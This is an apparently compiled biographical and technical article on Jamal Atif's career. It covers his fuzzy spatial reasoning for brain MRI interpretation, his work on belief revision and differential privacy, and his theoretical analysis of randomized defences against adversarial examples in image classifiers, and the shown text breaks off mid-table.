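# Jamal Atif: from spatial reasoning in medical images to the theory of adversarial robustness

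## Training, posts and public statements

Jamal Atif is a French computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI). He is vice-president for research and innovation at Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a public institution that brings together six engineering schools. Before that, he was a professor and vice-president at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. Alongside his university posts, he helped the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, plan its work on AI.

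Two problems run through much of Atif's research, and the first he worked on was recognising structures in medical scans. A brain scan reaches a program as a grid of brightness values. Nothing in the grid marks where one structure ends and the next begins, neighbouring structures can be almost equally bright, and a tumour can push healthy tissue out of its usual shape. Radiologists rely partly on knowing where structures should lie. In *From Generic Knowledge to Specific Reasoning for Medical Image Interpretation*, a paper for the 2007 IJCAI conference on AI, Atif, Hudelot and colleagues tried to give a program the same kind of knowledge. They started from the observation that spatial relations between structures vary less than the properties of the structures themselves, and used those relations to guide recognition.

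Later he studied attacks on classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs of animals by species. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change may be a tiny shift in the colour of many pixels, and a person still sees the same animal. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is a poor guide to how a model handles such attacks, because a model that gets 95 out of 100 normal photographs right may get nearly all of them wrong once an opponent chooses the changes. A defence has to hold against the worst small change, not just a typical one. From 2019, Atif and his co-authors studied whether randomness in the classifier helps defend against attacks, and they went on to treat the attacker and the classifier as players in a game.

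### From Paris-Sud to Dauphine

*Jamal Atif*, a bibliography on the website CSAuthors, begins with two conference papers from 2004. One describes an augmented reality system for removing kidney stones through the skin, and the other describes a software environment that combines several kinds of radiological image to guide a biopsy. Work on brain tumours follows in 2005, and for the next decade most of the titles concern images and the logic of interpreting them.

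By 2013 he was at Université Paris-Sud, in TAO, a machine learning and optimisation team at the university's computer science laboratory, according to the record of *Explanatory reasoning for image understanding using formal concept analysis and description logics* (Atif, Hudelot and Bloch, 2013). *Lattice-based representation and reasoning for image understanding*, an undated proposal by Atif and Isabelle Bloch for a doctoral project, lists him as a *maître de conférences*, a permanent academic post below professor, with the habilitation, the French qualification to supervise doctorates. Bloch was a professor at Télécom ParisTech and had also worked with him on the 2007 paper.

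Atif changed subject gradually, and was a member of a machine learning team while he was still publishing on logic and images. In 2018 he published a paper on revising beliefs in description logics, formal languages for defining concepts so that a program can draw inferences from them, and another on clustering the points of a graph without exposing any individual's data. The first papers on adversarial examples in his bibliography date from 2019. After that he also published on investment portfolios, the estimation of treatment effects and fairness in rankings, and by 2025 on how much large language models memorise when developers train them further on new data.

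The bibliography lists at least 101 papers from 2004 to 2025. IP Paris' *Jamal Atif appointed Vice-President of Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that he has more than 120 publications and has supervised more than fifteen doctoral students.

### Dauphine and the national AI programmes

In spring 2020 Atif was a professor at Dauphine, which is part of Université PSL, and a member of LAMSADE, the computer science and decision research laboratory that Dauphine runs jointly with the CNRS. He was also an adviser on data science and AI at INS2I, the CNRS institute for the information sciences. A footnote to CNRS Le Journal's interview *Les données des réseaux sociaux mobilisées contre le Covid-19* lists all three posts. He was also deputy scientific director of PRAIRIE, an AI research institute in Paris, according to another interview from that spring, Université PSL's *Using our data and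 know-how to aid decision-making during a pandemic*.

He became a vice-president of Dauphine in 2020. Jankowiak (2023), in *Comment l’université Paris Dauphine-PSL mise sur les thèses binômées pour développer l’interdisciplinarité*, reported for the news agency AEF info that he was responsible for digital affairs. He also founded and ran Dauphine Numérique, a programme that links the university's mathematicians and computer scientists with its researchers in management, economics, sociology, political science and law. Its subjects include the responsibility of algorithms, trust in them, and the rules that should govern them. At PSL he founded the Data programme, which promoted AI teaching in all scientific disciplines.

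PRAIRIE later became PRAIRIE-PSAI, one of the "AI clusters" of France's national AI strategy. Atif was its deputy director. IP Paris' French announcement, *Jamal Atif nommé vice-président Recherche et Innovation de l’Institut Polytechnique de Paris* (2025), gives his title as *directeur délégué* and links the role to creating the Paris School of AI within PSL. In February 2025 he was co-director of that school.

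His other large responsibility was PEPR IA, a government research programme that ranges from the mathematical foundations of AI to systems that use little energy or run on small devices. He was its scientific director for the CNRS. Jankowiak calls him its co-lead, which is consistent with that title because the CNRS steers the programme jointly with the computer science institute Inria and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies agency.

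IP Paris also credits him with a part in designing and carrying out national AI strategies from 2016 to 2023. The government launched its AI strategy only in 2018, so the earliest of this work must have been preparation. Three projects come up by name:

- Jean Zay is a national supercomputer that the CNRS operates for AI and other heavy computation. A March 2026 booklet from the CNRS gives its capacity in 2024 as 125.9 petaflops, or about 126 million billion operations a second. Researchers used it to train BLOOM, at the time the largest open multilingual language model.
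- AISSAI is a CNRS centre, founded in 2022, that brings AI researchers together with physicists, scholars in the humanities and others, through themed semesters, visiting researchers and fellowships.
- Choose France Rising Talents gives researchers early in their careers four years to set up and lead an AI programme of their own.

It is hard to tell how much he contributed to each initiative. The announcement describes him only as "participating" in them, and such announcements tend to be generous with credit. CNRS's *INS2I organization chart* (2023) lists him in August of that year as responsible for AI and digital infrastructures, and as one of five members of an AI task force under Olivier Cappé. Both positions lend some support to his having had a role in Jean Zay and the programmes around it.

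### MILES

The adversarial robustness papers date from Atif's years with MILES (Machine Intelligence and Learning Systems), the machine learning team at LAMSADE. MILES describes itself as a joint effort of researchers in theoretical computer science, applied mathematics and game theory. This mix matters for the later papers, which borrow a good deal from game theory. The team's interests include robustness against attacks, privacy, explainable AI, causal inference and neural networks that need less energy, with applications from health and robotics to art.

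Sources disagree about who leads the MILES team. In September 2025, IP Paris wrote in the present tense that Atif heads it. But Université Paris Dauphine-PSL's job profile for a lectureship starting in autumn 2025 names Alexandre Allauzen and Benjamin Negrevergne as the people in charge and asks candidates to contact them. The university's 2026 profile calls the same two people heads of the project. A handover when Atif left for IP Paris would explain the 2026 profile but not easily the earlier one, since universities normally advertise autumn posts months ahead. Perhaps Atif had led the team earlier and IP Paris drew on an old biography. The university's profiles are better evidence of the current leadership because applicants had to be able to use them to contact the team.

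Atif also published on fairness in these years. His page on IP Paris's research portal lists *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, a 2022 AAAI conference paper by Virginie Do, Sam Corbett-Davies, Atif and Nicolas Usunier. It concerns systems that choose what each user of a service sees, and aims to certify, while such a system is running, that it treats users fairly, judged by their own preferences. A shorter version appeared at IJCAI in 2023. IP Paris says that Atif's work has won several awards, some international, but does not name any.

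### The move to Institut Polytechnique de Paris

Atif started his current post on 1 September 2025. The six schools of IP Paris are École polytechnique, ENSTA, École nationale des ponts et chaussées, ENSAE Paris, Télécom Paris and Télécom SudParis. Bloch was a professor at Télécom Paris, which then had a different name, when she and Atif wrote their doctoral proposal.

The appointment followed a reform of the institute's governance that began in July 2024. His task is to set the strategy for research and innovation across the schools. This involves supporting the research departments and interdisciplinary centres, attracting researchers, and allowing for projects with high scientific risk. The institute wants research that addresses major public concerns, including the ecological transition, digital technology, health and defence.

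The CNRS booklet of March 2026 lists him as vice-president at IP Paris and still a member of his old laboratory, LAMSADE. He was still on IP Paris' executive team in July 2026, according to its *Jacques Pinget appointed Vice President for Corporate Relations* (2026).

### Public statements

Atif made his fullest public remarks on data and its uses in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Facebook had given researchers access to data on its users' movements through its Data for Good programme, and PSL was the first French university to get access. Atif was working with colleagues from Dauphine, two other PSL schools and the CNRS on tools to help the authorities decide how to lift the lockdown.

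He described the data to CNRS Le Journal as a graph that changes over time. Each node is an area, anything from a census district to a region, and each link shows how many people move from one area to another. The team combined movements from before the lockdown with current health data to project, place by place, how the epidemic might spread under different reopening plans. They also wanted to know whether mobility and population density predict the spread at all, which Atif told Université PSL was an open question.

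Atif was careful about what such models can do, and thought that claiming certainty would be boastful and against scientific method. The data were incomplete and noisy, and app users are not a representative sample of the population, so the team tried to quantify the uncertainty of every model. "As scientists, we don't take prescriptive action," he said. The results were to go first to epidemiologists and, only if they held up, to the scientific committee that advised President Macron.

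In both interviews, Atif said that the team used only data Facebook had already aggregated by area and had no interest in where any particular person went. Aggregation reduces the risk to individuals but does not by itself set a limit on what someone could work out about one of them, and Atif acknowledged that researchers were still actively working on anonymisation. Two years earlier, he had co-written a paper on differential privacy, a stricter approach.

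CNRS Le Journal also asked him about the contact-tracing app that the French government had just announced, which had no connection with his own project. The app was to use Bluetooth signals between phones to warn people who had been near an infected person. He said that inferring the distance between two people from the signal was still an unsolved technical problem. He trusted the European consortium working on the protocol to find good solutions, but thought citizens would still need convincing. He added that if a large part of the population agreed to share their movements, researchers could model individuals and not only areas. That would take further advances in algorithms and privacy protection, and he thought it acceptable only with people's consent.

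In June 2023 Atif spoke to AEF info about training researchers across disciplines. Dauphine had started a scheme of paired doctorates the year before. Two students from different fields, such as AI and law or AI and economics, study the same topic, and each writes a thesis in their own field. The first pairs worked on the business models of data brokers and on data protection tailored to the individual.

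Atif based his case for the scheme on what he had seen in the 2000s. Universities had opened many master's programmes in cognitive science, which combined computing, mathematics and psychology, but he said that neither psychology nor computer science departments hired the graduates. A student who splits a thesis between two disciplines risks being recognised in neither. He concluded that the institution, not the student, should bear the burden of interdisciplinary work. The obstacle is money. A pair of three-year theses costs about €200,000, according to Bruno Bouchard, then vice-president of Dauphine's scientific council. Atif said that with enough funds he would offer only paired theses, but also that nobody yet knew whether they were the right answer. His doubt seems safer than his enthusiasm, since he was relying on memory and not on data about graduates' careers.

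On 11 February 2025 he took part in a session at the École normale supérieure in Paris on public and private AI research and its consequences for society. The programme, ENS-PSL's *Jamal Atif*, lists his role at the Paris School of AI but does not include his remarks. The 2020 and 2023 interviews do not discuss the risks of advanced AI, and his technical papers on robustness do not indicate his views on those risks.

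When he joined IP Paris that September, he said he wanted to create conditions in which the institute's researchers could do work of the highest level and "develop disruptive innovation to serve society".

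## Reasoning about space to interpret medical images

Most of the structures that Atif and his co-authors tried to find lie deep in the brain. The lateral ventricles are fluid-filled cavities, one in each half of the brain, and they stand out well in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The caudate nucleus, the thalamus and the putamen are three masses of grey matter near each ventricle. They look much alike in a scan, so a program that relies on brightness can find grey matter but cannot tell which of the three it has found. Position helps to tell them apart, because the caudate nucleus lies beside the ventricle and the putamen lies further out. In *Model-Based Image Interpretation under Uncertainty and Fuzziness*, an overview of her group's methods, Bloch (2013) concluded that brightness in MRI is often not enough to recognise individual structures.

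A tumour makes brightness even less reliable. It can appear anywhere, with almost any shape or brightness, and the swelling around it changes how nearby healthy tissue looks. An atlas, a standard map of a healthy brain, also becomes hard to use once a tumour has pushed structures out of place. But a caudate nucleus squashed by a tumour will usually still lie beside its ventricle, though tumours disrupt some other spatial relations more.

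### From a phrase to a region

Anatomy textbooks state such facts in vague words. For example, no line separates the points that are "close to" the ventricle from those that are not. Fuzzy sets give these words a numerical meaning. A point belongs to a fuzzy set to a degree between 0 and 1, rather than being simply in or out as with an ordinary set. "Close to the ventricle" then becomes a map of the scan whose values fall from 1 next to the ventricle to 0 further away.

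For relations of direction, the researchers computed the map with dilation, an operation from mathematical morphology, the theory of operations on shapes. Dilation enlarges a shape by a chosen pattern. Bloch had published this treatment of direction in 1999, before Atif's first papers, and his work with her builds on it. Let m(y) be the degree to which point y belongs to the reference object, and let v(d) be the degree to which a step d fits the relation. The relation then holds at point x to the degree

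D(x) = sup over y of min(m(y), v(x − y)).

"Sup" is short for supremum, which in a finite image is the largest value. For each point x, the program goes through every point y and takes the smaller of two degrees: how surely y is part of the object, and how well the step from y to x fits the relation. It then keeps the largest of these values.

Take an image that is a single row of points. The reference object has m = 1 at position 2 and m = 0.6 at position 3, perhaps because its edge is blurred. For "right of", v is 1 for one step to the right, 0.5 for two steps and 0 for anything else.

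| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference object, m | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Right of" the object, D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Position 3 is one step from position 2, which gives min(1, 1) = 1. Position 4 is one step from position 3, which gives min(0.6, 1) = 0.6, and two steps from position 2, which gives min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. The program keeps the larger value, 0.6. Only position 3 is close enough to affect position 5, and it gives min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5.

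In a real scan, the pattern has to work in every direction. In *Local reasoning in fuzzy attribute graphs for optimizing sequential segmentation* (2007), Fouquier, Atif and Bloch made v decrease as the angle between the step and the required direction grows. For "near", they measured each point's distance from the object and converted it into a degree. They treated "adjacent to" as "very close to" because strict contact between two structures can depend on a single point.

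The same map shows how well a second object satisfies the relation. Fouquier and colleagues added up the overlap between the object and the region and divided by the object's size. In the row above, an object that fully occupies positions 4 and 5 is "right of" the reference to degree (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55. This measure does not penalise large regions, so a relation so loose that its region covers the whole image would get a perfect score without helping to find anything.

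### Putting anatomy into a formal vocabulary

A program also needs to know which relations hold between which structures. In *Fuzzy Spatial Relation Ontology for Image Interpretation*, Hudelot, Atif and Bloch (2008) built an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and the links between them, and attached fuzzy regions to its terms. They made each spatial relation a concept with its own properties, not just a link between two objects, so they could store a fuzzy pattern with "right of" just as they would store a region with "ventricle". They illustrated the ontology on brain structures in 3D MRI.

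Two years later, Hudelot, Atif and Bloch wrote such definitions in a description logic so that a program could reason with them. *Integrating Bipolar Fuzzy Mathematical Morphology in Description Logics for Spatial Reasoning* (2010) defines the right putamen as a grey nucleus that lies outward from, and close to, the right ventricle and thalamus taken together. Some inferences follow from the mathematics of dilation. For example, "close to the ventricle or the thalamus" describes the same region as "close to the ventricle, or close to the thalamus". The equivalence fails with "and", because a point can be close to two structures without being close to any place where they overlap.

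The 2010 paper also gave each relation a preferred region, where the structure should be, and a forbidden region, where it cannot be. It left a neutral area between them, since a point may be neither to the left nor to the right of an object. Hudelot and colleagues tried this on a scan with a ring-shaped tumour in the left half of the brain. On the healthy side, the putamen fell well inside the preferred region. On the other side, the tumour had pushed the putamen away from the midline, so it matched the preferred region only weakly and slightly overlapped the forbidden one. They then applied a further dilation, which enlarged the preferred region and shrank the forbidden one, and the putamen fitted again. However, a larger preferred region leaves the program more places to search. One scan is also not enough to determine how much to enlarge the region for the next patient.

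### Graphs and the order of recognition

In their 2007 IJCAI paper, Atif and colleagues stored anatomical knowledge as a graph, with a node for each structure and an edge for each relation between structures. A program can use this graph to find structures in the brain one at a time. It starts with the ventricle, which is easy to find, and looks for the next structure only where the relations allow. Each structure it recognises supplies more relations, so it makes sense to leave the most difficult structures until last.

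The order matters, and Colliot, Camara and Bloch had chosen it by hand in 2006. Fouquier and colleagues tried to compute it. Their test graph had four structures, all on the left side, and only relations of direction. They scored each relation by how well the target structure fitted the predicted region, and the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.97. They then searched for the best route from the ventricle to the putamen, judged by either its average score or its lowest score. By both criteria, the best route went from the ventricle to the caudate nucleus, then the thalamus, then the putamen, which was the order chosen by hand. By the lowest score, a shorter route that skips the caudate nucleus tied with this one, and they chose the longer route. A third criterion, which selected the route whose combined region was least fuzzy, put the thalamus before the caudate nucleus. The agreement with the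 hand-chosen order is therefore encouraging, but it depends partly on the criterion. The number of possible routes also grows so fast that they kept to small graphs.

For patients with tumours, the group learned from examples which relations to trust. They compared the relations between hand-outlined structures in healthy and diseased brains, and gave each relation a degree of stability. A program can discard unstable relations, give them less weight, or widen their regions. In one case with a tumour near the ventricle and the grey nuclei, weighting by stability changed the program's route, which then went from the ventricle to the thalamus and directly to the putamen.

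If a program working in sequence gets one structure wrong, it will look for the next in the wrong place. Fouquier, Atif and Bloch (2012), in *Sequential model-based segmentation and recognition of image structures driven by visual features*, let the program check whether each result was consistent with the known relations and, if necessary, go back and try a different order. They also used a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image most likely to catch the eye, to help choose the next structure.

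### Narrowing down every structure at once

Nempont, Atif and Bloch (2013), in *A constraint propagation approach to structural model based image segmentation and recognition*, avoided having to choose an order by treating all the structures together. For each structure, the program keeps two fuzzy regions: a lower bound, which the structure must cover, and an upper bound, which it cannot exceed. The bounds start far apart, and each anatomical relation is a constraint that can bring them closer together.

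*Images et modèles*, a set of lecture slides by Bloch (2015), gives the rule for "A lies inside B". The program removes from A's upper bound whatever lies outside B's upper bound, because A cannot extend beyond B. It then adds A's lower bound to B's, because B must contain everything that A is known to cover. The program applies the constraints repeatedly, since a change to one structure's bounds may allow a change to another's. For example, it removes from the left caudate nucleus's upper bound any part that is not on the outer side of the left ventricle. Once the bounds are tight enough, the program draws the final outline of each structure by finding a minimal surface, roughly the smallest boundary that fits the image and stays within the bounds.

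Many earlier methods first divided the image into regions and then tried to label them, so a poor division could spoil the result. The 2013 method forms the regions during the search. According to Bloch, the sequential and global methods both performed well even when large tumours had deformed the normal structures. But her overview covers her own group's work and gives no error rates.

### Outlining the tumour

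A program must locate a tumour before it can determine which spatial relations the tumour has disturbed. In 2009 Atif published a paper with Khotanlou, Colliot and Bloch on finding brain tumours in 3D MRI by combining fuzzy classification, symmetry analysis and deformable models. A thesis on the same methods, *3D brain tumors and internal brain structures segmentation in MR images*, describes the steps. The program first separates the brain from the rest of the head, then roughly locates the tumour in one of two ways. Symmetry analysis compares the two halves of the brain. They look much alike in a healthy brain, so a range of brightness that is common in only one half may indicate a tumour. Fuzzy classification gives each point a degree of membership in each type of tissue, taking its neighbours into account. Finally, the program refines this estimate with a deformable model, a surface that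 moves towards the edges in the image while spatial relations to the surrounding tissue constrain its movement.

The thesis tested tumour segmentation on 20 scans taken with a contrast agent, a substance that brightens some tumours, and on 10 FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid. The images covered several types of tumour. The method needed both kinds of scan to run without human help. When it had only the contrast scan, a user sometimes had to step in. A separate test used 10 contrast scans to find the ventricles, caudate nucleus and thalamus in brains with tumours. These samples are small for such a varied disease. Deep neural networks that learn from scans labelled by experts have since become the standard method for this task.

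### Interpretation as a search for explanations

A doctor who has the outlines still needs to know what kind of abnormality the scan shows. From 2011, Atif and his co-authors treated this question as one of abduction, or reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. In *Explanatory relations in arbitrary logics based on satisfaction systems, cutting and retraction*, Aiguier, Atif and colleagues (2018) defined explanation precisely. Given some background knowledge, a statement explains an observation if it is consistent with that knowledge and the two together logically imply the observation. Many statements usually qualify, so the program also needs a way to choose among them.

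Yang, Atif and Bloch (2017), in *Raisonnement abductif en logique de description exploitant les domaines concrets spatiaux*, worked through a scan of a brain tumour that the contrast agent had not brightened. Their knowledge base defined two specific kinds of small tumour that fit this description. A peripheral one lies in the outer region of the brain, far from a ventricle. A subcortical one lies deeper, to the right of the right caudate nucleus. Logic alone could not choose between them, so the authors measured the relations in the scan:

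- For the peripheral tumour, membership of the outer region held to degree 0.89 and "far from a ventricle" to 0.34. An explanation is only as good as its weakest part, so it scored 0.34.
- For the subcortical tumour, membership of the deeper region held to degree 0.81 but "right of the caudate nucleus" only to 0.11, so it scored 0.11.

The program chose the peripheral tumour, as Yang and colleagues expected. The result is fairly fragile, because the two regions scored almost the same and the decision depended on comparing a degree of distance with a degree of direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the values depend on how the fuzzy relations are defined and relied only on their ranking, but a stricter definition of "far from" could reverse the ranking too. They also applied the method to a photograph of a pole-vaulter, in which people had outlined the athlete, the pole and the bar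 by hand. There, "crossing the bar" scored 0.75 and "approaching" scored 0.

An earlier version of the idea, which Atif and colleagues published in 2014, stayed closer to morphology. It used erosion, which shrinks a shape and is the counterpart of dilation. An observation is compatible with a set of possible situations. Eroding the set strips away the situations at its border, and the best explanations are those that fit within what remains just before the set vanishes. Shrinking the set rules out many candidates, so the program has fewer explanations to compare. Atif and colleagues carried out the erosion on a lattice, an arrangement of concepts from general to specific, and proved the procedure sound and complete. In 2018 Aiguier and colleagues extended it to a wide range of logics by replacing erosion with any operation that meets weaker conditions.

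### Revising beliefs by relaxing them

Sometimes a new fact contradicts the background knowledge and can't be explained until that knowledge changes. Belief revision is the study of how to change beliefs while giving up as few as possible. Its standard rules, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, require among other things that the revised beliefs include the new fact, that they be consistent if the new fact is itself consistent, and that no belief be given up if the new fact doesn't conflict with the existing beliefs.

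In *Belief Revision, Minimal Change and Relaxation* (2015, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2018), Aiguier, Atif and colleagues proposed relaxing the old beliefs step by step until they are compatible with the new fact. Suppose a program believes that a structure is to the right of the ventricle and close to it, then learns that it is not close. One simple way to relax the belief is to also allow every situation that differs from it in one respect, which adds "right but not close" and "close but not right". Only the first agrees with the new fact, so the program keeps "right of" and gives up "close to". This step resembles the dilation that made room for the displaced putamen, but it enlarges a set of possible situations instead of a region of the brain.

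The original AGM theory assumes that a logic has the usual connectives, including "not". Several logics used in computing, including some description logics, lack full negation. Atif and his coauthors therefore worked only with sentences and the situations that make them true. They showed that their relaxation-based operators satisfy the AGM rules in this general setting, and built concrete operators for several description logics.

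### What the approach offered and what it cost

These methods are attractive mainly because a person can inspect the reasons for an answer. A radiologist who doubts the verdict "peripheral tumour" can trace the score of 0.34 to the distance from a ventricle, look at the scan, and dispute either the measurement or the definition. In 2017 Yang and colleagues contrasted this with image-captioning neural networks, which could describe a scene but not explain it. Language models now write explanations on request, so the stronger contrast today is that a person can check every step from the stated knowledge to the conclusion.

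People have to supply that knowledge by writing down the anatomy, deciding what "near" means for each application or collecting annotated scans from which to learn it, and adding every disease the program should consider. The reasoning also takes a lot of computation. In the description logic that Yang and colleagues used, the time for a single consistency check can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and their method explores every branch of the search. The brain example had only thirteen concept definitions. Several of these papers illustrate a method on only one scan or a handful, so they don't show how often it would be right in a hospital.

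Deep learning for medical images often needs large datasets that experts have annotated, as Khanna, Michael and colleagues (2023) noted in *Learning Generalized Medical Image Representations Through Image-Graph Contrastive Pretraining*. Written anatomical knowledge could make up for some of the missing examples, and Bloch tried to combine this knowledge with neural networks after Atif had turned to statistical learning. With Riva, Gori and colleagues (2021), she set out in *Approximation of dilation-based spatial relations to add structural constraints in neural networks* to penalise a network during training when its output violates known spatial relations. Networks learn by following gradients, but dilation does not have one everywhere because it keeps only the largest value. They replaced it with convolution, which adds the contributions up. This was less accurate than other approximations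 but much faster. They tested it on simple artificial shapes and had not yet used it to train a network on scans.

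## Differential privacy and noise as a defence

Atif moved gradually from images and logic to machine learning. According to his bibliography on CSAuthors, he published on machine learning methods for classifying images as early as 2007. From 2013 he worked on learning compact representations of signals, including recordings of brain activity, and in 2016 and 2017 on ways to speed up large machine learning computations. Only four of the bibliography's twelve entries for 2018 concern logic, morphology or the representation of concepts, and one of those four, on belief revision, goes back to 2015.

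The logic papers end in 2018, and the work on robustness starts abruptly the next year. Five of the seven entries for 2019 concern adversarial examples, although two of those are versions of the same paper.

Rafael Pinot, who worked at both the CEA and Dauphine, connects Atif's work on privacy with his work on robustness. Pinot was first author of Atif's earliest privacy paper, from 2018, and of several of the robustness papers that followed. Those papers give scientific reasons for moving from one subject to the other, but they don't discuss why Atif left image interpretation.

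### Clustering a graph with private weights

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. The computation has to involve chance. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A random computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise. Further calculations on a private result do not weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original data.

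Pinot, Morvan and colleagues (2018), in *Graph-based Clustering under Differential Privacy*, applied this idea to graphs. In their example, each node is a website, an edge joins two sites that share visitors, and the weight of the edge depends on how many they share. They treated the list of edges as public and the weights as private, because the weights reveal something about individuals' browsing. Two sets of weights count as neighbours if no single weight differs by more than a fixed amount μ.

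The method finds groups of similar nodes. It treats weights as distances and starts from a spanning tree with a small total weight. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Cutting the tree's longest edges splits the nodes into groups, which can be shaped like rings or crescents. Many earlier private methods could not find groups with these shapes.

Noise enters at two points, and each uses half of the privacy budget ε:

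- The program builds the tree one edge at a time. It doesn't always take the lightest available edge but draws one at random, and lighter edges are exponentially more likely. This step comes from Pinot (2018), in *Minimum spanning tree release under differential privacy constraints*.
- It then adds random noise to the weights of the edges in the tree. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

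An ordinary clustering algorithm cuts the noisy tree and releases the groups. This step doesn't use the true weights, so it causes no further loss of privacy.

Pinot and colleagues tried the method on two artificial datasets of 100 points each, one with two concentric circles and one with two crescents. At ε = 1 and ε = 0.7 it recovered the main groups, sometimes with one stray point, but at ε = 0.5 its groupings deteriorated. They showed these results as pictures, without error rates. They had built the graphs to satisfy the condition their theory requires, with weights from 0.1 to 0.3 inside a group and above 0.9 between groups.

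The privacy proof for the noisy weights has a gap. Laplace noise has to match the total change across all the numbers released. A tree on 100 nodes has 99 edges, so if each weight can change by μ, the total change can reach 99μ. The proof uses noise scaled to a single μ. As written, the guarantee for this step holds only if one person's data changes the weights by μ in total. Someone who visits many websites would change many weights. The random choice of the tree does not have this problem.

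### From databases to photographs

Adversarial robustness, like differential privacy, concerns small changes to an input. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) described both problems with one definition in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*. Let M be a random computation that turns an input x into a distribution over outputs. Both privacy and robustness require that whenever x and x′ are within distance α of each other, the distributions M(x) and M(x′) differ by at most ε. For privacy, x is a database and α is one record, while for robustness, x is an image and α is the largest change the attacker may make.

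They measured the difference with the Rényi divergence. For distributions p and q over a finite set of outputs, the divergence of order λ is

D_λ(p, q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^λ.

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.2), the Rényi divergence of order λ = 2 is 0.061. As λ falls towards 1, it approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.037 here. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities, here log(0.9/0.8) = 0.118. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits this logarithm. Pinot and colleagues concluded that when robustness and privacy are both defined with the Rényi divergence, an algorithm is robust exactly when it is Rényi-private, apart from inputs that have zero probability of occurring. The proof is immediate because the two definitions then coincide.

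Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) had already connected the two subjects in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, which applied differential privacy to the pixels of an image to guarantee a classifier's predictions. They stressed that this is separate from protecting the training data. A hospital that trains a classifier privately protects its patients' records but gets no defence against altered scans, and adding noise to the scans doesn't protect the records used for training. Pinot and colleagues suggested that developers who need both protections could handle them together with the same tools. The mathematics carries over, but developers would still have to add noise in two places.

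### Noise in the classifier

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, used the connection to analyse a defence that others had tried without much theory. The defender adds random noise each time the classifier receives an image, either to the image itself or to the values inside the network. This makes the classifier randomized, so it may label the same image differently each time. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

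Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The original image x then becomes a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the attacked image x + τ becomes a cloud of the same shape centred on x + τ. The Rényi divergence between the clouds is

λ · ‖τ‖² / (2σ²),

where ‖τ‖ is the length of the attacker's change, or the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The network then processes the noisy image. By a result called the data processing inequality, no processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the same limit applies to the labels, however complicated the network is.

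The robustness theorem extends this to noise inside the network. If the defender adds the noise after a given layer, the largest change the attacker can cause in that layer's output replaces ‖τ‖. Later layers don't affect the limit. The theorem also gives a different formula for many other kinds of noise from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions.

If σ = 0.5 and the attack makes a change of length 0.25, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (λ = 1) is 0.25² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.125. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability can then move by more than √(0.125 / 2) = 0.25. A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" in 80% of draws will therefore still do so in at least 55% of draws after the attack. Doubling the change to 0.5 quadruples the divergence to 0.5 and doubles the limit to 0.5, so the guarantee for "cat" falls to 30%. At length 1 the limit reaches 1, and the inequality no longer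 provides any guarantee.

These changes are small. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between −1 and 1. A change of length 0.25 spread evenly over them shifts each number by 0.0045, just over half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An attacker can also put the whole change into a few pixels.

### Ordinary and adversarial risk

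A classifier's ordinary risk is its expected error on unaltered inputs, and its adversarial risk is its expected error when an attacker may make the worst allowed change to each one. For a randomized classifier the attacker has to choose the change before the noise is drawn. Pinot and colleagues proved that if no allowed change moves the output distribution by more than ε, then

adversarial risk − ordinary risk ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H(M(x)))].

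Here E is the average over inputs and H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its answers over the labels. The entropy is zero if the classifier always gives the same answer to an image. Large amounts of noise make ε small but raise the entropy. With enough noise, the classifier becomes perfectly stable but useless, because it picks labels at random.

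With ε = 0.125, the bound is 0.12 for a classifier with zero entropy and 0.36 for one that splits its answers 90 to 10 between two labels on every image. The increase is partly an artefact of the proof, which compares one random answer to the original image with a separate random answer to the altered one. These answers can differ even when the images are identical. For the second classifier, the bound is still 0.28 when the attacker changes nothing and the true gap is zero.

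### What happened under attack

The authors trained networks on CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. They added noise during training as well as in use, because a network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones. They tested the networks with three attacks that improve a change to the image step by step, each limiting or penalising a different measure of the change's size. ElasticNet uses the sum of the pixel changes, Carlini–Wagner their Euclidean length, and projected gradient descent (PGD) the largest single one. At each step of an attack, they averaged over 80 random draws of the noise so that it would not merely confuse the attacker.

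The percentages of CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly were:

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | ElasticNet | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 38.4 |
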